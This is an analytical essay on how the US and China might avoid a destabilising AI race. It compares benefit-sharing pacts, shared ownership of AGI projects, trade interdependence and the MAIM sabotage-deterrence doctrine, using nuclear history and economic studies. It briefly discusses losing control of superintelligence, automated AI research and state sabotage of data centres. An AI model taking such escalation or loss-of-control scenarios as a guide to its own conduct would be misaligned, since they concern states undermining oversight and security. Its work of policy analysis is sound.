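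A bigger weakness is that the deal requires the laggard to accept losing the race. In the example, transformative AI has a 4% chance of arriving each round, so it takes 25 rounds on average, and the laggard suffers the consequences of defeat from then on. The laggard accepts because it would probably lose anyway and can expect many rounds of free technology first. If it believed the next discovery would decide the race, it would have much less reason to comply. Stafford and Trager also leave out sabotage and war, which a laggard in that position might consider.

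### What happened with nuclear technology

The first attempt at a nuclear bargain between the main rivals failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity and promote peaceful uses. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and would not give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

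The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its programme while trusting the United States to disarm at the end. It was also only three years from building a bomb. In Stafford and Trager's terms, it may have been too close behind the United States to settle for peaceful technology.

The United States then began to share nuclear technology while asking for little in return. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower committed the country to spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India used them to develop the nuclear device it tested in 1974.

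The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more explicit. By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons technology, but it offered nothing to the countries that would give up the option of having these weapons. Those countries, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The superpowers added two articles to win them over. Article III requires inspections but forbids them to hamper civilian development. Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear equipment and knowledge.

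Stafford and Trager see this as an example of their pact. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. They acknowledge that other things also held countries back, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. They also cite the historian Dane Swango, who argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping members and was willing to help some non-members. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whom they also cite, finds that it became one later. After India's nuclear test, most suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and some countries joined to get it.

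Even on the favourable reading, the treaty bound countries well behind the superpowers. The superpowers went on building warheads for two more decades. The nuclear record therefore suggests that access might persuade a middle-sized country not to build frontier AI, but it gives much less reason to think access would persuade China.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The most serious objection to the nuclear bargain is that it spread the capability it was supposed to contain. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. Help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, had the same effect. Fuhrmann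 concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

His 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, sets out an earlier version of the method. It treats each country in each year as one observation and tests whether the agreements a country has accumulated predict when it starts a weapons programme or gets a bomb. Help could make a bomb cheaper to build, and could also make a country want one, because scientists who are close to building it ask to go further. South African officials said their weapons programme grew out of a "technological can-do mentality", although the country was also increasingly isolated and worried about Cuban troops in Angola.

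The main reply, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), looks at power stations instead of agreements. More than 20 of the countries that signed agreements on nuclear power never started building a power reactor. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.25% for countries without one. Including reactors under construction reverses the comparison, to 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for those without. Once Miller allows for wealth and industry, the odds are 1.4 times as high for countries with reactors working or under construction, but he can't distinguish this from no effect. The odds are about seven times as high for countries with an industrial base as for those without one.

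These percentages come from about 15 programmes, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The same is true of success rates. Of the countries that sought the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme got it, as did three of the eight without one.

Miller thinks that nuclear power stations make it technically easier but politically harder for a country to build a bomb. They attract inspectors and spies. They also make a country dependent on imported fuel, which it could lose if it tried to build a bomb. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Iraq after 1981, North Korea and Israel did much of their weapons work without an energy programme, which made it easier to hide.

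Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measure different things. A trained scientist keeps her knowledge if relations with the supplier worsen, whereas a power station needs new fuel. Help that a country can keep seems more dangerous than help that it has to go on receiving. Suppliers have therefore tried to withhold the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel. In the 1970s the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking or restricting such sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. It has had more trouble getting other suppliers to agree on a general rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), President Bush asked them in 2004 to stop selling this technology to any state that did not already have it, but they could not reach consensus.

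### Who would get what from an AI bargain

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies offer a similar deal for AI. Members would regulate their most advanced systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe ones, and keep dangerous ones away from non-members. Poorer countries could choose from cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. A country that broke the rules would risk losing its supply of advanced chips. This threat is serious for now because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

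O'Keefe suggests receiving countries should take the lead in deciding what they get, partly because some of them feel that nuclear assistance never delivered what was promised. He also expects the plan to be much weaker if China makes its own advanced chips and stays outside it.

William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes one joint project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s. The terms depend on a country's position:

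| Position | What it gives up | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier training outside the project | 52% of the equity and votes |
| Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands | The same | 15% between them, and a switch that can shut down the data centres |
| Later members | The same | A chance to buy part of a further 23%, with votes for countries but not for companies |
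| Non-members "in good standing" | Training above a set size without permission, and attacks on members | Part of a reserved 10%, paid access to models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty |
| Everyone else | Nothing | No AI-related trade |

The size limit starts at 10²⁷ computing operations for one training run. The United States could win ordinary votes on its own, but a major decision, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass one. In Forethought's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders must also agree, though its draft treaty omits this requirement.

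The founders would share power, since they could stop the project. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model. Non-members would get only benefits. Decisions about whether a country is in good standing would count as major, so the United States could not revoke a country's standing by itself. But with 52% of the votes, it could block any decision, including one to restore a country's standing.

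China could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes that Washington would refuse. Half of the reserved 10% of equity is split equally among countries and half by population. As a non-member, China would receive only about 1% of the equity if it were one of 150 countries in good standing and had a fifth of their people. In the earlier bargaining example without growth, a laggard with an even chance of winning a war needed 39% of future value. To accept the deal, a government in that position would have to care far more about the promise to respect its sovereignty than about the money, and it would have no switch to enforce that promise.

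### What governments offer now

China has the broadest offer. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Kenya, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Elijah Mwangi, a scholar in Nairobi who strongly favours the Chinese approach, describes the offer in an article for allAfrica. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and centres for applying AI that China would run with regional bodies such as the African Union. In September, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Mwangi does not mention anything the receiving countries would have to give up.

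Five thousand places over five years is not many for the whole developing world, and free models probably matter more. According to Mwangi, Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. But China can't offer these models in exchange for restraint, because anyone can download them, including countries that refuse to hold back.

The United States sells its technology abroad through a programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025. The Commerce Department promotes packages of chips, data centres, models and applications that American companies put together. The programme aims to make other countries rely on American AI instead of Chinese AI. Sellers must obey export controls, but the order does not require buyers to promise that they won't build frontier models.

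Some American analysts want more in return. After Trump scrapped a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying chips, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a revised version that would use chips as leverage in deals with countries that might side with either the United States or China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended giving other countries access to useful AI applications, partly so that they would feel less need to acquire the computing power to build frontier models. It also wanted safeguards on data centres in the Gulf, mainly to protect the American lead by preventing the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power.

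So neither power's main offer trades access for a promise not to build. Competition between them makes such a trade harder, because a country that dislikes one supplier's conditions can turn to the other. Miller cites studies that found the same problem among nuclear exporters. Conditions on nuclear exports became strict only once suppliers coordinated. In 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear sites, and the main group of suppliers followed in 1992. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, where they could in principle discuss common conditions.

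### Sharing without arming a rival

O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave the agreement and use the shared chips and models to build what it had promised not to. A leader can limit this danger in several ways, but each makes the offer less valuable.

The leader could share only older models. In Stafford and Trager's pact, this keeps the gap constant because the laggard has stopped its own research. But a laggard that cheats gets both the old models and its own discoveries. Old models can also still be dangerous. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus when it was new, it still can two years later, even if its owner has since built something far better.

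Another option is to share models that do one job, such as reading X-rays or forecasting harvests. A country could gain a lot from these while learning little about building AGI. But it is hard to decide which models are safe to share. Reactor fuel contains about 2–3% uranium-235, and a bomb should have at least 90%, so inspectors can check the percentage. AI has no equivalent measure of danger, and O'Keefe points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does. Many countries will also want general-purpose models because those are the most useful.

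The strongest safeguard is for the leading country to keep the model within its borders and let foreigners use it over the internet. The leading country can then watch for misuse and cut off any country that breaks the deal. This arrangement most resembles supplying reactor fuel, although users can collect the model's answers and train their own model on them.

The leader's power to cut off a country that cheats also lets it cut off one that has kept its word. Suppose a country values its own AI programme at 30, and the leader offers access worth 5 a year if the country gives the programme up. If the country values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit now, permanent access is worth 50 and it accepts. If it sees a 20% chance each year that the leader will end the access for good, the offer is worth only about 18 and it refuses. It would accept only if it put the yearly risk below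 about 7%.

The country might accept a 20% risk of losing access if it could restart its programme. If restarting would still be worth 20 when the access ended, the offer would be worth about 31, slightly more than the programme. The leader would also have a reason not to end the access, since doing so would bring back a competitor. But to be able to restart, the country would need to keep its engineers and many of its chips. That would also make it easier to cheat, so inspectors would have to monitor the remaining engineers and chips.

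The International Atomic Energy Agency has partly addressed countries' fear of being cut off from reactor fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve in Kazakhstan, from which a country in good standing can buy fuel if its normal supply fails for political reasons. A neutral body could similarly hold a copy of an AI model, with enough chips to run it, and keep serving any country that had honoured its side of the deal. The leader would have to trust that body to protect the model from theft. The leader would also have to keep supplying newer versions, because a reserve model would lose much of its value within a few years.

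## Shared ownership and trade as a deterrent to sabotage

A foreign government has a reason not to damage an AI project as long as it owns part of it. But the leading country can later seize foreigners' shares in the company that builds the AI, just as it can cut off their access to the AI.

Suppose a state owns a fraction a of a rival's AI project worth V, and sabotage would destroy a fraction d of the project's value. The state can't be sure of ever collecting its share, so let h be the chance that the rival would have honoured its holding. It refrains from sabotage if

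h × a × d × V > S

where the left side is its expected financial loss and S is its strategic gain from sabotage, such as more time to catch up.

If the state owns a fifth of a $2 trillion project, sabotage would destroy half of it, and the rival has an even chance of honouring the holding, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 trillion, or $100 billion. China's economy produces that much in about two days. Changing one number at a time gives:

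| What changes | Expected loss from sabotage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 billion |
| The rival is certain to honour the holding | $200 billion |
| Sabotage destroys a tenth of the project | $20 billion |
| The state owns only 1% | $5 billion |
| The rival has frozen the holding for good | $0 |

If the United States froze China's shares during a trade dispute, China could then wreck the project without hurting its own investments. If China still saw a 20% chance of getting the shares back, it would have $40 billion to lose. But the threat of a freeze strengthens the deterrent if the host country reserves it for sabotage. An attacker would then forfeit its whole holding, including its claim on the surviving half of the project, which would double its expected loss to $200 billion. This works only if the host can identify the attacker.

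A government that distrusts the host country is unlikely to buy the shares. A fifth of the project costs $400 billion at the market price, but a government that thinks it has an even chance of keeping the shares values them at $200 billion. The leader might have to sell the shares at half price or give them away.

A government that bought shares could sell them before attacking. Russia got rid of most of its US Treasury bonds in the spring of 2018, almost four years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But selling $400 billion of shares in one company would be slow and easy to notice, and an agreement could forbid sales for several years.

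The attacker's own AI companies might also win the damaged company's customers. If they captured a third of the $1 trillion that sabotage destroyed, the attacking country would gain about $333 billion and lose $100 billion. Shared ownership is therefore a weak deterrent for a country with a strong AI industry, and weaker still if its government fears for its survival.

### Open global investment

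Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) is the most developed proposal for shared ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, even to rival powers, perhaps with a limit on each country's stake, such as 20%. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a dangerous product. But it would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

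A company could divide its votes differently from its profits. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares pay the same profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Suppose a company has 95 class A shares and five class C shares. If China owns 20 of the class A shares and the American government owns all the class C shares, China gets 20% of the profits but only 0.4% of the votes. Negotiators could move from benefit sharing towards power sharing by changing the mix of shares.

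Several measures would make it harder for the host government to seize the company. The government could write its promises into laws and treaties, and the company could keep data centres and some intellectual property in other countries. Governments could also share control of an off switch. Each would regularly send a coded message to the data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, at least six would have to withhold theirs to stop the data centres.

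Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. First, property law is old and well tested, so it may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. Second, wide ownership would give powerful people at home and abroad a personal reason to defend the company, offer rival countries an alternative to hostility, and spread the benefits somewhat more widely. Multinational companies already protect themselves this way in countries with unreliable courts, by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors. Third, the model is close to how AI companies already operate, so governments could adopt it quickly.

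He also argues that it would be less unequal than a nationalised American project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned all of a national project in equal parts, the coefficient would be 0.96.

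This comparison assumes that the nationalised project would give foreigners nothing. If the United States gave just 6% of the project to the rest of the world in equal parts, the Gini coefficient would fall to about 0.90. Bostrom expects taxes on profits and dividends to spread the gains from open investment further, but a nationalised project could also fund foreign aid. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among people, while the danger of sabotage depends on a few governments. The coefficient could still be 0.90 if China bought no shares and so had no investment to lose.

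### Objections to open investment

Some critics doubt that foreign governments would trust any American promise, especially under President Trump. Bostrom has replied that foreigners still buy American government bonds at interest rates that are not very high by historical standards, so they seem to trust the country's financial commitments more than its other promises. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary times, but the United States has never had to decide whether to let a rival keep a fifth of something that might determine which of them dominates the world.

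Other critics point out that Chinese law protects investors less well than American law does, so the model might work only in the United States. Bostrom accepts that this makes a Chinese version less likely, but thinks it would still be better than a Chinese project in which foreigners had no secure rights. However, if American investors can't count on keeping their shares in Chinese AI companies, those shares do little to deter the United States from sabotaging the companies.

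Critics also object on moral grounds that open investment would let founders and early investors keep enormous gains from technology that they believe put everyone's lives at risk. Bostrom answers that governments should be wary of punishing people after the fact for following the existing rules. They could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion, but a tax near 100% would amount to confiscation.

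The most serious problem for stability is that the leader could invite a rival to invest while still holding it back. In the version with a single AGI company, governments might help the company by denying advanced chips to its competitors, and the United States would keep its existing powers to obstruct rival countries. China would then have a share of the profits but even more reason to fear dependence. Bostrom concedes that China might continue its own AGI programme even if it had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect its shares. He hopes that investment would make the programme somewhat smaller or less urgent.

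### Do companies with the same owners compete less?

Shared ownership could also slow a race. If two rivals each owned a fifth of the other, the loser would get a fifth of the winnings. In the contest model, sharing the winnings this way cut each side's effort from 25 to 15. But managers decide how hard a company competes, and they may ignore what their shareholders own elsewhere.

*Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) tested whether shared ownership weakens competition between American airlines. An investment fund that owns part of two airlines on the same route loses money when they undercut each other. The paper measured how fares changed as the overlap in ownership on each route changed, and found that they were about 3–7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Fewer passengers flew where overlap increased, so rising demand probably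 doesn't explain the higher fares.

In 2009 the fund manager BlackRock bought a competitor, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a small part of what either company managed, so the purchase changed the overlap in airlines' ownership for reasons that had little to do with fares. Azar and colleagues used only this change to estimate that common ownership raised fares by 10–12%. This could happen without funds ordering airlines to raise prices, because managers may compete less when no large shareholder pushes them to compete harder.

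The economists Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this, arguing that the result came from changes in the airlines' market shares, which also enter the measure of overlap. When they tried to hold market shares fixed, overlapping ownership no longer predicted fares. In *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that this test mishandled routes that airlines joined or left. If one of two equal airlines left a route, the test still recorded the remaining airline's share as 50%, although it was now 100%. With a corrected test, they again found that fares rose with overlapping ownership.

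*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that shared ownership of airlines by most kinds of shareholder was associated with higher fares, but shared ownership by the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares. The study tests the theory that owning companies in many industries has the opposite effect from owning competitors in one. The airline evidence gives some reason to think that shared ownership can soften competition, but only with some kinds of owner.

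An AI race is more like competition between inventors than a price war. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Innovation* that shared ownership can either encourage or discourage research. A company's discoveries often help other companies, so owners who hold shares in all of them gain more from its research, but they gain less if a discovery mainly takes customers from another company they hold shares in. More shared ownership went with less innovation at about half the American companies studied and more at the other half, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that ownership caused the difference. Leading AI companies learn from one another's research and compete for the same customers, so shared ownership could lead them to do either more research or less.

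Drug development offers a closer parallel, because investors in startups can end a project by refusing to fund it. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) found that investors with stakes in competing drug startups held back the lagging projects and steered those companies towards other work. The study covered 481 startups, and 39% of them shared an investor with a close competitor, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. For example, the investment firm NEA backed two companies developing obesity drugs. When one moved ahead in trials, NEA stopped funding the other, which switched to diabetes.

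A shared investor with that much control could persuade a lagging AI company to work on something else. But minority stakes alone don't seem to have that effect. Microsoft and Nvidia have both agreed to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two laboratories still compete fiercely. This is an imperfect test, because Microsoft and Nvidia also sell the laboratories computing power or chips, and a race increases their sales. No investor can cut off funding to both the leading American and Chinese AI companies.

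### Does trade prevent war?

Countries also have a financial stake in each other through trade. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that modern economies were so closely linked that even the victor would not profit from war. Four years later Germany fought Britain, its largest export customer. Angell had not claimed that war was impossible, and the First World War did ruin much of Europe. But it showed that governments may fight despite enormous losses.

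Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, examined nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They report that when both states in a pair depended on their trade with each other, the yearly chance of a military dispute was 43% lower than for a typical pair. Peaceful relations also encourage trade, so Oneal and Russett tested whether past trade helped predict disputes after accounting for how often a pair had fought before. It did, which suggests that trade itself helps to keep the peace.

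Other researchers have reached different conclusions from the same kind of data. Katherine Barbieri found that trade increased conflict, although her critics attribute this to how she measured interdependence. In *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, Ward, Siverson and Cao tested such models on disputes not used to build them, and concluded that the models fitted their original data too closely and had not identified how trade or democracy affects conflict. A modest benefit from trade is plausible, but the 43% figure is probably too precise to rely on.

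In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) agree that economic ties are associated with peace but doubt that the fear of losing money explains it. In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, each would accept anything above $30 to avoid a war. If shared investments make war $10 more costly for the first state, it will accept anything above $20. Its rival can then demand more, and may still misjudge how much the first state will concede. Ownership would similarly make China less willing to sabotage an American project, which could make the United States less careful about provoking China.

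Gartzke and colleagues think that economic ties, especially financial ones, help states show how determined they are without fighting. A government that frightens off foreign investors during a dispute accepts a loss that a bluffing government might avoid. Similarly, a rival state with a large stake in an American AI company could sell that stake in protest, which would be a more convincing warning than a verbal one.

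Their argument applies mainly to wars that begin because one side misjudges the other. In Powell's model of preventive war, both sides know each other's strength, and making war more destructive does help keep the peace. The inequality is therefore more useful against a preventive attack than against a crisis that begins with a bluff, provided the attacker would bear enough of the damage.

Expectations of future trade may matter more than its current volume. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a state that depends on trade is peaceful if it expects the trade to continue, but may become aggressive if it expects others to cut it off. Japan relied on the United States for most of its oil. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and soon stopped selling it oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Copeland thinks that similar fears about access to markets and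 raw materials influenced Germany before 1914.

Some statistical evidence supports this idea. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, Russett and Oneal (1998) found that conflict was 38% less likely when trade was both substantially higher and growing faster than usual, although this figure combines the effects of the amount of trade and its growth. If Copeland is right, a Chinese stake that Beijing expects to keep would be stabilising, while one it expects to lose next year might encourage it to act now.

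### When one side controls the connections

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why dependence can make countries less secure. Many international networks have a few central hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012, for example, Western pressure led the SWIFT banking network to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

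A shareholder in a foreign AI company has the same problem. The host country controls the share register, the courts and usually the data centres, so it can hurt the shareholder much more easily than the shareholder can hurt it. A rival that understands this may avoid buying shares or insist on some control over the project itself.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. The possibility of losing this money had not prevented the invasion. Perhaps the Russian government didn't expect such a large freeze, or perhaps it valued Ukraine more than the money. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and use the income from the frozen assets to repay the loan.

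The freeze on Russia's reserves probably made China less confident that Western governments would honour its investments in a crisis. Russia lost access to its reserves because it had attacked another country. If governments freeze assets only after an attack, a country with investments abroad has more reason not to attack and little to fear if it stays peaceful. But China would have to believe that the United States and its allies would keep to that rule in a dispute over Taiwan or AI, when the two sides might disagree about who had started it.

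### How closely American and Chinese AI are linked

The United States and China depend on some of the same suppliers but own little of each other's leading AI developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American AI developers use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. The most advanced chip factories need machines from ASML, a Dutch company. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and precision equipment.

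Both governments have used these links as leverage. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, though it has changed the details several times. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, then agreed after Trump and Xi Jinping met to suspend them for a year. Each side has reason to expect the other to restrict supplies again, and under Copeland's theory that expectation makes the remaining trade less effective at preventing conflict.

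The United States restricts both outgoing and incoming investment. Rules that took effect in January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese AI and require investors to report others. Bostrom notes that a government committee can also block foreign investors or limit their votes and access to information. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Under open global investment, a host government would have to rule out forced sales of this kind.

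Foreign investors own parts of the leading American laboratories, but they mostly come from friendly countries. Japan's SoftBank said it owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and state funds from Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic. None of these laboratories has named a Chinese state fund among its main investors. Chinese investors could still hold small indirect stakes through shares in SoftBank or another listed company. If those stakes came to 0.1% of a $2 trillion project, sabotage in the earlier example would cost China only $500 million.

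Foreigners own more of the large Chinese technology companies that develop AI. The Dutch investment company Prosus owns more than a fifth of Tencent, and Americans can buy shares in Alibaba in New York. But foreign shareholders in Tencent and Alibaba own shares in Cayman Islands companies, which control some of their businesses in China through contracts. If Beijing refused to enforce those contracts, the shareholders would have little protection.

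The strongest shared interest may be in Taiwan's factories, because a war there could stop the production of most advanced AI chips. American export controls have weakened China's stake in the factories. The fewer of TSMC's best chips Chinese companies can buy, the less China would lose if a war destroyed the factories, and the larger the share of the damage that would fall on its American rivals.

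## Threats of sabotage compared with assurances of a share

A laggard that doubts the leader will share the benefits can rely instead on its ability to sabotage the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence based on this ability, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power lets its rivals know that it will disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, so that they expect such a bid to fail and have little reason to attempt it.

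The attacks would start small and get worse if the rival carried on. A state might secretly spoil training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Rivals have two reasons to stop a leader from building superintelligence. The leader might use it against them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. A promised share does not reduce the risk of losing control, so a laggard that fully trusted the leader's intentions could still want to stop a project that might kill the laggard's citizens.

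The name MAIM echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting before a rival becomes dominant. The threat can therefore work even if nobody could tell who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

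### What the threat requires

A laggard has to see the leader's project, recognise when it becomes dangerous, have the means to stop it, and avoid starting a war.

Detecting a rival's AI project may be fairly easy. Hendrycks and Khoja note that security at most AI companies is lax and that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology. It is harder to tell what the project can do. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. They can also improve a finished model considerably by giving it better tools. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach that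 it could detect only through inspections.

The laggard needs a red line to decide when to sabotage the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI takes over research gradually, so a leader could approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that once the leader crossed the line, it might reach superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond.

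Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. IAPS agrees that this would probably give China time to notice and respond, unless a breakthrough caught it by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But it is harder to tell whether a laboratory has automated its research than whether a country has lost power, and two governments could disagree about it in good faith.

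Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, but enforcing such a line would also delay useful AI.

Frontier AI is vulnerable to sabotage because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. States could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks may also miss most of their targets. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war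 games he has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them.

Slowing the leader might be enough for a while. Suppose the laggard is six months behind and its sabotage sets the leader back nine months. The laggard is now three months ahead, so the former leader has the same reason to sabotage it. Such sabotage could hold both sides back for as long as each can reach the other's projects. However, *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, predicts that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without giant data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as temporary, and hope it will last until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

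Escalation is the greatest danger. If developers learn to keep hackers out, missiles will be the only means of sabotage left. A state might then risk nuclear war by firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes that its rival is training a dangerous system there. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that a series of milder steps is safer than an improvised attack. They are partly right, since a government that expects a rival to dominate it may attack even if it never announced a policy of doing so. But announcing a policy also puts a government's reputation at stake, so it might attack in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have held back.

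The threat may also give the leader no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives up its programme loses it just as surely as one whose rival destroys it. Suppose a project is worth 100 to the leader and sabotage has a 30% chance of wrecking it for good. Carrying on is worth 70 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the leader carries on.

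Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined leader would have to spend heavily to protect its project and might choose less alarming methods. Offering the leader a share of the benefits would answer the objection more directly. If stopping gave the leader a place worth 75 in a joint project, a 30% chance of sabotage would be enough to make it stop.

### Whether a rival could trust a promise instead

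Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use it only peacefully.

This is probably true of unsupported assurances. But in the earlier model from Patell and Guest, a rival can hold back without trusting the leader if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough.

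MAIM also depends on trust. A state that stops its project must believe that its rivals will leave it alone and won't build superintelligence themselves. Inspections and the power to strike back can support that belief, but they can also support a promise to share the benefits of AI.

### The two routes under the same tests

| Test | Threat of sabotage | Assurance of a share |
|---|---|---|
| What each side must know | The laggard must know how far the leader has got, and the leader must know what would provoke an attack | The laggard must know what the leader owes it and what would happen if the leader didn't pay |
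| After a misjudgement | The laggard may attack a harmless project | The laggard may wait until it is too late to enforce the promise |
| Against a secret project | It fails, because the laggard can't sabotage a project it hasn't found | It fails if the project lets the leader escape the penalty for not paying |
| With a large lead | It works while the laggard can still damage the project | It works while someone can still make the leader pay |
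| Cost in peacetime | Constant spying, and data centres that remain exposed | Regular payments and inspections |

Misjudgements could be common under MAIM even if intelligence is good. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the leader makes a real bid for dominance. The laggard's spies detect a real bid 90% of the time, and in 5% of the years without one they mistake ordinary progress for a bid. Correct alarms then occur in 1.8% of years and false alarms in 4.9%, so almost three-quarters of alarms are false. A laggard that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a harmless project. Starting with mild sabotage would make these mistakes less harmful, but it would also warn a leader that really was making a bid.

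A laggard that relies on a share may make the opposite mistake and keep collecting payments while the leader prepares to stop them. This mistake doesn't cause a war, but the laggard may discover it too late.

Neither threats of sabotage nor assurances of a share work well when one state has a large lead. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack. Such a state could probably also escape the penalties for breaking a promise to share.

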